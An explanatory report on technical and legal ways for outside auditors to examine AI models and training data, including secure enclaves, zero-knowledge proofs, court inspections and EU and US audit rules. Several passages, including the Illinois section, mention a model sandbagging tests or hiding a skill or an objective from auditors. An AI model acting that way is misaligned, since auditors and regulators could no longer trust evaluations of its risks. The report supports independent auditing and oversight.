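Academics who studied Facebook relied on the company to extract the data correctly, but the company left out about half of its American users. An auditor who tests a model on the developer's own computers depends on the developer in much the same way. Giving the auditor the weights would end that dependence, but the developer could never take them back. Several techniques let an auditor examine a model without receiving its weights. They differ mainly in how much the auditor must still take on trust, and an ordinary interface requires the most.

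### Research interfaces

An auditor who sends questions to a model through an API gets back only text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that the text doesn't show which model wrote it or whether the company cut the answer short. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists cheaper substitutes a company could use without customers noticing, such as a smaller model at busy times or an old answer to a similar question. A developer under audit might instead give the auditor a better-behaved version than its customers get.

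A research API with deeper access has the same weakness. It could supply activations for the auditor's probes, but the auditor would have to trust the developer that the activations came from the right model.

The developer can also see every test question. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and inflate its score. It cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. A promise not to store the questions helps, but the auditor can't check that the developer kept it. Some questions are also dangerous to share, such as a government's tests of what a model knows about biological weapons.

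### Sending code to the data

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher send a program to the confidential material and get back only the result. Beers and Toner describe a 2023 project that used it at Dailymotion, a French video platform, to find out whether the platform's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, organised the project.

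1. Dailymotion uploaded a table to a secure server. It listed videos with their titles and tags, and how strongly the algorithm recommended each one.
2. It gave the researchers mock data to help them write their program without seeing the real table.
3. The researchers submitted their question, the program, and an explanation of what the program would do.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the program to run on the real table.
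5. The researchers received the result, which was that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

A program for this purpose might release only two numbers, the average recommendation score for suggestive videos and the average for all other videos. A reviewer should notice if the program would print the whole table instead. Because the researchers never saw the data, the two sides could skip the extensive legal review that such projects usually need. Twitter and LinkedIn took part in similar projects.

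The researchers still had to trust Dailymotion to upload a complete and accurate table and to run their program unchanged. Beers and Toner mention that future versions could stop a company from deleting records before an audit or swapping in a different model. Mock data shows the format of the real data but not anything unexpected in it, so a researcher who gets a strange result has to write another program to investigate, and the company has to approve that program too.

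### How trusted execution works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is hardware that isolates a computation so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. Normally, data is unencrypted in a computer's memory while a program uses it, so whoever runs the computer can read it. A TEE encrypts its memory with a key that the chip creates when the TEE starts and destroys when it stops. According to Anthropic, even the core of the operating system can't read this memory, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that programmers use to watch a running program.

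This protection is of little use if the sealed computer runs the wrong program, so the TEE must also prove what it is running. Trask and colleagues describe this proof, called attestation. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that anyone can use to check that a signature is genuine. As the TEE starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the original.

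The auditor sends the TEE a random number and gets back a signed report containing the hashes and that number, so the auditor knows that nobody is replaying an old report. The auditor then compares the hashes with those of software that the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, has inspected. If they match, the auditor can send the test questions, encrypted so that only this TEE can open them.

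The same method works for two parties who don't trust each other. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the attestation, enters a number and learns only the answer. In an audit, the developer enters the weights, the auditor enters the test, and the program outputs the score.

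OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied biology questions, and the TEE ran only code that both had approved. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took less than two hours. But neither side risked exposing anything secret, because the model was GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with public weights, and the test used five rows of a public dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the main uncertainty as whether organisations with different ideas of what to keep secret could agree on what to run.

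### Tying a result to one model and one test

A score is easy to misuse if nobody can tell which model produced it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to prevent this. The developer and the auditor each encrypt their material and load it into a new TEE, which computes separate hashes for the model, the test questions and the code that runs them. After running the test, the TEE signs a record of the hashes and the result and publishes it in a public log.

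The developer can't later claim the score for another model, because changing a single weight would change the hash. The auditor can't pretend to have used a different test either. Customers can also use the record if the developer runs its public service inside a TEE. That TEE compares the model's hash with the log before answering, and each answer comes with proof that it came from the audited model.

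Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their TEE was extremely slow because it could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No TEE, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, eight cores (same hourly price as the TEE) | 3.54 | $3.01 |
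| No TEE, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper gives the TEE's overhead as 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares an ordinary processor without a TEE to a GPU. On the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran without a GPU. Some newer GPUs can work with a TEE, and the protection typically adds only 5 to 7% on them, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

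Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress each weight to four bits to fit the model in the small memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU. Their design lets a TEE certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model, but not that the two have the same abilities. If compression removed a dangerous skill, an audit of the compressed model would not detect that the full model still had it.

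### The first test of a secret model

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first use of a TEE to test a leading company's proprietary model on secret questions. Two auditors, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used questions from the industry group MLCommons, which had never shown them to any model. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

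The code that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets, so a developer may not want the auditor to read all of it before approving it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, for example, but not one that opens a network connection. Whoever launches the TEE can also switch it off, but gets no other extra power.

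Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions was too much work, so the auditors could not have all of it inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the TEE's operating system from its public code to confirm that the hashes were right, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

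These gaps matter because a TEE protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. Google was both the developer and the cloud provider here, and it supplied part of the proof. Most of the paper's authors also work for Google or OpenMined. An auditor who distrusted Google would want to run the test on another company's cloud. In theory Google could accept that, since the TEE would protect its weights there too.

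The pilot was still a big step forward from the GPT-2 trial, because both sides had something to protect. Beers and Toner had already argued in 2025 that developers could no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. Their argument was premature then, because the only trial with a frontier developer had used a public model. It is more convincing now, at least for black-box tests of a model small enough to run on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs working together, a setup that Trask and colleagues plan to try next.

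### Looking at the internals

A TEE doesn't by itself give an auditor deeper access. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff read the model's answers, as they could have done through an API. An auditor who wants to study activations needs a program that measures them inside the TEE, and the developer needs some assurance about what information will leave it.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a design with both. It adds two parts to the secure hardware. The first is a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", through which the auditor can request signals from inside the model but not the weights. The second is a controlled exit that everything leaving the TEE must pass through, which is meant to limit how much of the model anyone could extract. The paper formally describes the possible attackers and analyses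 the remaining risks. It also describes three ways to deploy the system, which divide trust differently so that more developers might agree to take part. It concludes that the secure hardware is ready for use, but that the interface still has to be built and tested.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a similar design. Its interface gives auditors white-box access, letting them record activations, change them to see how the model's behaviour shifts, trace which parts of the model handle each token, and compute gradients for the input. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the secure computing platform, report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs with tools for recording activations. Protecting the computation added 33 to 38% to the running time.

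That figure leaves out a larger slowdown, which comes from the recording tools. GPUs normally run a model quickly by replaying a recorded sequence of instructions, but the recording tools work only if the computer issues each instruction separately. In one set of measurements, a task took 0.445 seconds in the fast mode without protection, 1.567 seconds with the recording tools, and 2.168 seconds with both the tools and the protection, almost five times as long as in the fast mode. This is slow but usable for an audit, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could use the slow mode only for the layers the auditor is studying.

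### Why the exit needs limits

Suppose one layer of a model produces 8,192 numbers, called activations, for each token, and each number takes up two bytes. That is about 16 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes for a million tokens. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. An auditor who exported the activations of nine such layers for a million tokens would therefore export more data than the model's weights contain.

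A one-gigabyte export limit would stop anyone from simply copying the weights, but an export's size does not measure how much it reveals, and some small exports could even reveal weights. Many of a model's weights form tables that turn the numbers entering one step into the numbers leaving it. If a table has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, someone who knew both sets of numbers for 8,192 sufficiently different tokens could, in principle, work out the whole table by solving simultaneous equations. Those numbers would take up only about 270 megabytes. Rounding would make the answer imprecise, but the limit leaves room to export more tokens, which would improve it.

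The exit therefore has to control the kind of data as well as the amount. One option is to run the auditor's probe inside the TEE and release only its result for each transcript. This reduces the export from 16 kilobytes per token to a few bytes per transcript. But the auditor then can't look at the activations to find out why the probe gave a strange result. Automatic limits will also work poorly for written findings, which still need the kind of human review used in trusted research environments.

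### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It can then attach a proof to an answer, and anyone with the right software can check that the committed model produced that answer. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's computers or any chip maker.

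An auditor can check a calculation without repeating it. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 tables in the ordinary way takes about 550 billion individual multiplications. To check a claimed answer, one can pick 8,192 random numbers, multiply them by the two original tables in turn, multiply them separately by the claimed answer, and see whether the results agree. This takes only about 200 million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost never pass if the random numbers come from a large enough range. Proof systems for AI models use more elaborate checks of this sort and also hide the tables.

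Producing the proof is the expensive part. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) puts the cost at $2,417 for one model that classifies small pictures. Proofs for some simple models cost much less. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for small models that use tables of data, and extends the method to MobileNet-v2, an image model designed for phones.

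Language models are far larger, but progress has been quick. In 2024, zkLLM handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on a smaller model and proposed a much faster method, which takes milliseconds but reveals some of the weights in each proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which aims to prove how a developer trained a model, also covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, and Solberg reports that it has handled a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 400.7 billion parameters.

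| System | Largest model | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, partly estimated | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

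The hardware differed, so the times are only roughly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick also needs less computation than its size suggests, because it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

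FlashProve is fast enough for an audit. By default, each proof checks a single token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer given as one letter. With one GPU, an auditor could generate a proof for every answer to 10,000 such questions, each up to about 1,000 tokens long, in 26 hours. FlashProve is still too slow for a company's everyday traffic. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

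A bigger problem for auditors is that FlashProve's proofs are about a slightly different model. A proof requires exact arithmetic, but companies run their models with rounded numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests it is handling. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On two sets of text, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token 6.8% and 9.4% of the time. An audit could measure the whole-number version precisely and still be slightly wrong about the model people use.

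Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculations the real model performed, with a tolerance for rounding. The commitment also covers the developer's hidden instructions to the model. But with the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. The demonstration of a full proof took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is far from ready for frontier models.

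Zero-knowledge proofs also don't keep the auditor's questions secret. The developer sees every question because it has to run the model to produce the proof. A TEE can hide the questions, so an auditor who worries most about leaked questions may reasonably prefer it, even though it means trusting a chip maker.

### What the auditor still has to trust

A TEE moves much of the auditor's trust from the developer to the companies that make the chips. Researchers have found ways to attack this hardware. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the hardware lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also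 makes it easier to steal the secrets, because a thief would need to break into only one of the machines.

Neither a TEE nor a proof can establish that the developer supplied its real material. *Trustless Audits* gives the example of an audit of Twitter's algorithm, where the auditor also needs evidence that the input data is genuine and that the company prepared it correctly. Even a valid proof that a program ran properly on Facebook's incomplete data would not have helped anyone.

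The auditor also needs to know that the audited model is the one in use. The auditor can check this with a hash or commitment, but only if the developer's public service supplies evidence along with its answers. Checking a sample of answers would take much less work than checking them all. If a developer used a different model for 1% of its answers, an auditor who checked 300 random answers would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The developer would have to commit to its answers before it learned which ones the auditor had picked. Even then, the check would miss a model that only the developer's staff use, unless the auditor already knew it existed.

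Research without a fixed plan is harder still. An interface, like India's clean rooms, can offer only what its designers anticipated, and someone has to work out what a new kind of measurement could leak before allowing it. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review already took more effort than the computing, and that effort would multiply if every new idea needed its own review.

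*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure systems auditors could have and those that exist. For now, the most practical arrangement may be to combine a TEE with embedded evaluators. The evaluators could explore the model at the developer's offices, decide what to measure, and then run the test in a TEE so that outsiders can check the result.

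## How have outsiders been allowed to examine training data?

A model's weights don't list the texts it was trained on, so an auditor who wants to know whether a developer used pirated books, or which texts led to an unwanted behavior, may need the training data. In the 2025 auditing game, the teams that found the hidden objective had access to both the model's weights and its training data.

The first difficulty in examining training data is its size. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* that a model such as Meta's Llama 3 has around 100 billion training examples. Reading one example per second nonstop would take about 3,200 years. Outsiders have to search the data instead, and can easily miss whatever they don't think to search for.

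Cheng and colleagues give four reasons why developers keep training data secret. Choosing good data is one of the main ways they compete. Some of the data is licensed on terms that forbid sharing it, and some is personal, such as users' conversations with a chatbot. The data may also contain evidence against the developer. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. OpenAI has had to hand over internal messages about deleting material from one such library, Library Genesis, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The main risk of showing an auditor a model's weights is theft, but showing the training data also risks a lawsuit, which helps explain why outsiders have had to sue for access.

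### Inspection by court order

In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors inspect its training data. Futurism described this as the first time the company had given any outsider access to the data. A federal magistrate judge in California then adopted the two sides' rules, which required the inspection to take place in a secure room, on a computer without internet access (Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024)).

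A later order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), let the New York Times and other publishers inspect data that Microsoft held from the later stages of training OpenAI's models. The publishers' expert might, for example, want to count how often Times articles appear in that data.

1. The publishers name the expert at least five business days ahead, and the expert signs a confidentiality agreement.
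2. If the expert needs special search software, the publishers supply a licensed copy seven days ahead. Microsoft can't unreasonably refuse to install it.
3. The expert shows photo identification, signs a log, leaves all phones and other devices outside, and works on a secured laptop. The room is open from 8:30 to 5:00, but Microsoft must make a reasonable effort to let long searches run overnight.
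4. The expert may write down the number of matches or the names of files, but may not copy any of the training data into the notes.
5. To take out an extract for a court filing, the expert saves it in a folder called "Print Request". Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object. If the two sides can't agree, they go to the judge.

Microsoft may watch the expert, but only from outside the room and only to prevent copying. It must also provide a second, unmonitored room nearby with internet access where the publishers' team can talk.

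Anthropic and the authors suing it proposed nearly the same rules in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025). A useful addition would be a directory of the training data on the secured computer, with brief descriptions of how the data was laid out.

These rooms are small trusted research environments where the developer checks the outputs. Unlike in an embedded assessment, a judge can overrule the developer's objections and even order it to hand data over. In January 2025, a court in California made OpenAI give the authors a complete dataset called English Colang. OpenAI used the dataset to build GPT-4, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit (Correct)* (2025). OpenAI had defended a far smaller "20,000-word solution". The court took OpenAI's security concerns seriously, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles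 Heat Up* (2025). It kept the dataset's size secret and ordered the two sides to write a stricter security plan.

Court inspection has major drawbacks as a form of public oversight, though. Microsoft's data was for "attorneys' eyes only", so even the publishers' own journalists couldn't see it. The lawyers were looking for their clients' work, so they had no particular reason to look for medical records or instructions for making weapons, and they probably couldn't have disclosed it publicly if they had found any.

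### Erased results and undisclosed searches

OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines (simulated computers running on its servers) to search its data. The publishers said that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI shut down some searches while they were running. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024) reports that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results on one of the machines.

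The loss of folder structure and file names made the recovered material much less useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* says the publishers had to redo weeks of work. Their lawyers said they had no reason to think OpenAI had caused the loss on purpose. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the publishers themselves had requested, and the two sides then argued over whether the change had deleted the results or only reformatted them (Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024)).

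The loss of the publishers' results was probably an accident, and it would have been easy to guard against. If an intermediary had kept a nightly copy, the publishers would have lost at most a day's work, and nobody would have had to argue about who was at fault.

In July 2026, the publishers made a more serious accusation and asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their filing, News Plaintiffs (2026), quotes OpenAI telling the court in September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". The court had set up the inspection on that understanding. But in April 2026, an OpenAI witness testified about an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The publishers say this testimony showed that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles, and had used them.

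OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to make an "end run around proving their case". According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), it also pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent. It had argued earlier that the Giraffe tool didn't do what the publishers were asking for. That may be true, since a tool built to stop a chatbot from reciting articles may not be good at counting them. Outsiders can't easily judge, because much of the testimony is redacted in the public copy of the filing.

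If the publishers are right, they spent months on searches that OpenAI could have done better. Apollo Research's parity rule, under which outside evaluators get whatever the developer's own testers had, would help here if it covered search tools. An auditor could also ask the developer for a signed list of the searches it had already run. The publishers made their first requests in February 2024 but did not get sworn testimony about OpenAI's searches until April 2026.

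They had similar trouble with records of ChatGPT conversations. They asked for 120 million and settled for a sample of 20 million. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after a court order, with 19 billion redactions. The judge estimated that this came to more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March 2026, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

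Access can be of little use without an index. OpenAI had resisted producing a set of 78 million of these conversations. In May 2026, it told the publishers that the set had been on their inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers hadn't known it was there. A directory like the one in the Anthropic agreement might have prevented months of argument.

### What researchers can do with open data

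Outsiders can inspect a public dataset without a court order. In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked the dataset for images of child sexual abuse.

Thiel couldn't inspect the images directly, because viewing or keeping child sexual abuse images is a crime. LAION had published scores estimating how likely each image was to be unsafe, so Thiel started with the links that scored highest. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service compared digital fingerprints of those images with fingerprints of known abuse material. Thiel then searched for other images that closely resembled the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

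The study, published that December, found 3,226 suspected entries, or about one in every 1.8 million. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and the search focused on images with high scores.

LAION withdrew the dataset when the findings came out. In August 2024 it released a repaired version, after removing 2,236 links that matched child protection organisations' lists. But it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained on them, much as UK Biobank could not recall its old files.

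This was a very good result for an audit that needed nobody's consent. Besides the list of links, Thiel used LAION's own safety scores to decide where to start. Openness also has a drawback, because anyone who downloaded LAION-5B got the links to the illegal images. Still, a company that collected images from the same websites and kept its dataset private might well have the same images in it, and no outsider could run Thiel's check.

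### Guessing from the model's answers

Outsiders can sometimes work out what is in a closed dataset from the model alone. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. Using the DE-COP method, they showed each model a real passage mixed in with paraphrases and asked which was the original. A model that picks the original unusually often was probably trained on the book.

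GPT-4o scored 82% on paywalled passages, where guessing would score 50%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised the free samples better than the paywalled text, and the much smaller GPT-4o Mini recognised neither. A small model may have trained on a book without memorising it, so the method can miss books that were used in training. A high score also doesn't show where the text came from. OpenAI might have copied the books, or users might have pasted passages into ChatGPT.

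An auditor who could query the dataset would have much better evidence. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI in which outside evaluators queried a non-public training dataset without seeing sensitive data. Querying works well when the auditor knows what to look for. An auditor who has only a strange answer from the model has to start the search from that answer.

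### Tracing an answer back to the data

Researchers use training data attribution to look for the examples that most influenced a particular answer. They want to know how the model's behaviour would have changed if a given example had been missing. The surest way to find out is to retrain the model without that example, but this takes far too much compute for a large model, so they estimate the effect with gradients.

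Suppose a model has only two weights, and raising either makes the audited answer more likely, with the first having twice the effect. These effects can be written as (2, 1). A training example that pushed the weights by (3, 0) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6, so it helped produce the answer. One that pushed them by (1, −2) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so it made no difference. Influence functions, the usual method, also correct for how far the rest of the data would have let one example move the weights.

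For a frontier model, these lists have around 100 billion numbers instead of two, and computing one for every training example takes about as much computation as training the model again. Cheng and colleagues describe a shortcut that compresses each list to about 16,000 numbers and stores the results. The compressed lists for 60 billion examples take up about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. The developer creates them once, and each later query searches them for the closest matches.

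Under one proposal, governments could require developers to let qualified auditors search for the training examples that most influenced a model's answer. An auditor who found a chatbot giving detailed advice on poisons, for example, could submit that answer to the search tool. To protect licensed or private text, the tool could return only the title of a book or the name of a website. The auditor would still learn where to look without reading the whole dataset.

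Influence is often spread over many training examples, so the top few may explain very little of an answer. The most influential example may also not be the one that most resembles the answer, which makes the results hard to check by eye. Influence functions don't suit multi-stage training, which frontier models go through. In mid-2024, nobody had tested the compressed method on a frontier model, and Cheng and colleagues expected it to take two to five years to become efficient and accurate on such models.

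Attribution also can't prove that something is absent from the training data. If a developer left its pirated books out of the index, the tool would return the next most influential examples, and nothing would look wrong. An auditor could test for this by getting the model to recite a long, distinctive passage word for word and then searching the index for it. If the passage wasn't there, the index would almost certainly be incomplete. The test would miss omitted texts that the model can't recite.

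### Europe's public summaries

Cheng and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that governments would make developers publish their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish only a summary of the training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement took effect that August for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

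| Kind of data | What the summary discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest | The individual items |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer has such licences, and for what type of content | The licensors and their works |
| Web pages the developer collected | Names of its crawlers, collection dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and every individual page |
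| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services | The conversations |
| Text or images made by AI | The commercially available models that produced them | The material itself |

Smaller companies only have to list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. They report the total amount of data only in broad bands. One band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of another.

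A large newspaper could probably learn from a summary that a developer had collected pages from its website, but a novelist couldn't learn whether a particular book was in the data, and the owner of a small blog would probably not find it among the listed domains. The summary wouldn't help anyone find something as rare as the images in LAION-5B. The developer writes the summary itself, and the Act's preamble says that the EU's AI Office should not check the data work by work for copyright compliance. An auditor could use the summary to decide what to ask for, but would still need someone with the power to make the developer answer.

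## Who can require access, and who should run it?

The European Commission can require access in Europe. Nobody in the United States can yet, although Illinois will require audits from 2028 and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. A developer can hire an auditor and still show the auditor very little, so the table separates the duty to have an audit from the right to access.

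| Measure | Must the developer have an outside audit? | What can the auditor see? | What if the developer refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate the model | The model and its source code, on the Commission's behalf | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions, if it signed the Code | "Appropriate" access, which the Code doesn't define | The Commission may look harder at whether it obeys the Act |
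| Illinois law | Yes, every year from 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary" to check that it obeys the law | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California laws | No | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nothing |
| White House accord | Yes, by its own promise | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No legal penalty |

### Europe

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when the most capable models may pose risks across the EU. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse access.

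Unlike almost every other auditor of a frontier model, these experts don't need the developer's consent. But only the Commission can start an evaluation. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding a skill can tell the AI Office, but the Office may not act. Article 92 also names source code but not activations or gradients, so a developer could dispute whether access includes them.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they obey the Act, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers who signed promise to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, they must also give some outside evaluators, whom they choose, free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version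 with the fewest safeguards.

### American states

Illinois passed the first American law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The frontier laws of California and New York don't require these audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them for companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has followed the framework and the rest of the Act's main section.

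The auditor's right of access depends on that task. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for hacking skill and to add safeguards if the score is high. The auditor can clearly demand the test results and the records of the release decision. If the auditor suspects sandbagging and asks to fine-tune the model, the developer could reply that it ran the test it promised, so fine-tuning is unnecessary. The auditor could answer that the Act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, and that a test the model can sandbag is a bad control. Both readings are plausible, and the Act doesn't mention model internals or name anyone to settle the dispute quickly.

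The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction. The attorney general, who enforces the law, also receives the redacted version, and so starts with only that when deciding whether to open an investigation that might uncover the rest.

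The penalties are small too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. A developer with something serious to hide might willingly pay $1 million to keep it hidden, though it would also have to explain itself in public.

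California has instead started by setting rules for auditors. One of two laws signed in September 2026 creates what Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The other creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not assess whether a company's controls satisfy state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of licensing auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027 (Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

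California's plan to register auditors before requiring audits makes some sense, because an audit requirement is worth little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. But registration will give auditors no more right to see a model's training data than unregistered auditors have today.

### The White House accord

The two-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 sets out four layers of checks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team makes sure that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

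The accord's auditor has a better question to answer than the Illinois auditor, because checking whether the controls work goes further than checking whether the company followed its framework. But Mascellino's account mentions no right to any particular access, and the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has met the hiring deadline even if the auditor has not yet seen any documents. OpenAI says its embedded pilot already meets its commitments, but one of the pilot's assessors complains that it can't assess what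 it set out to.

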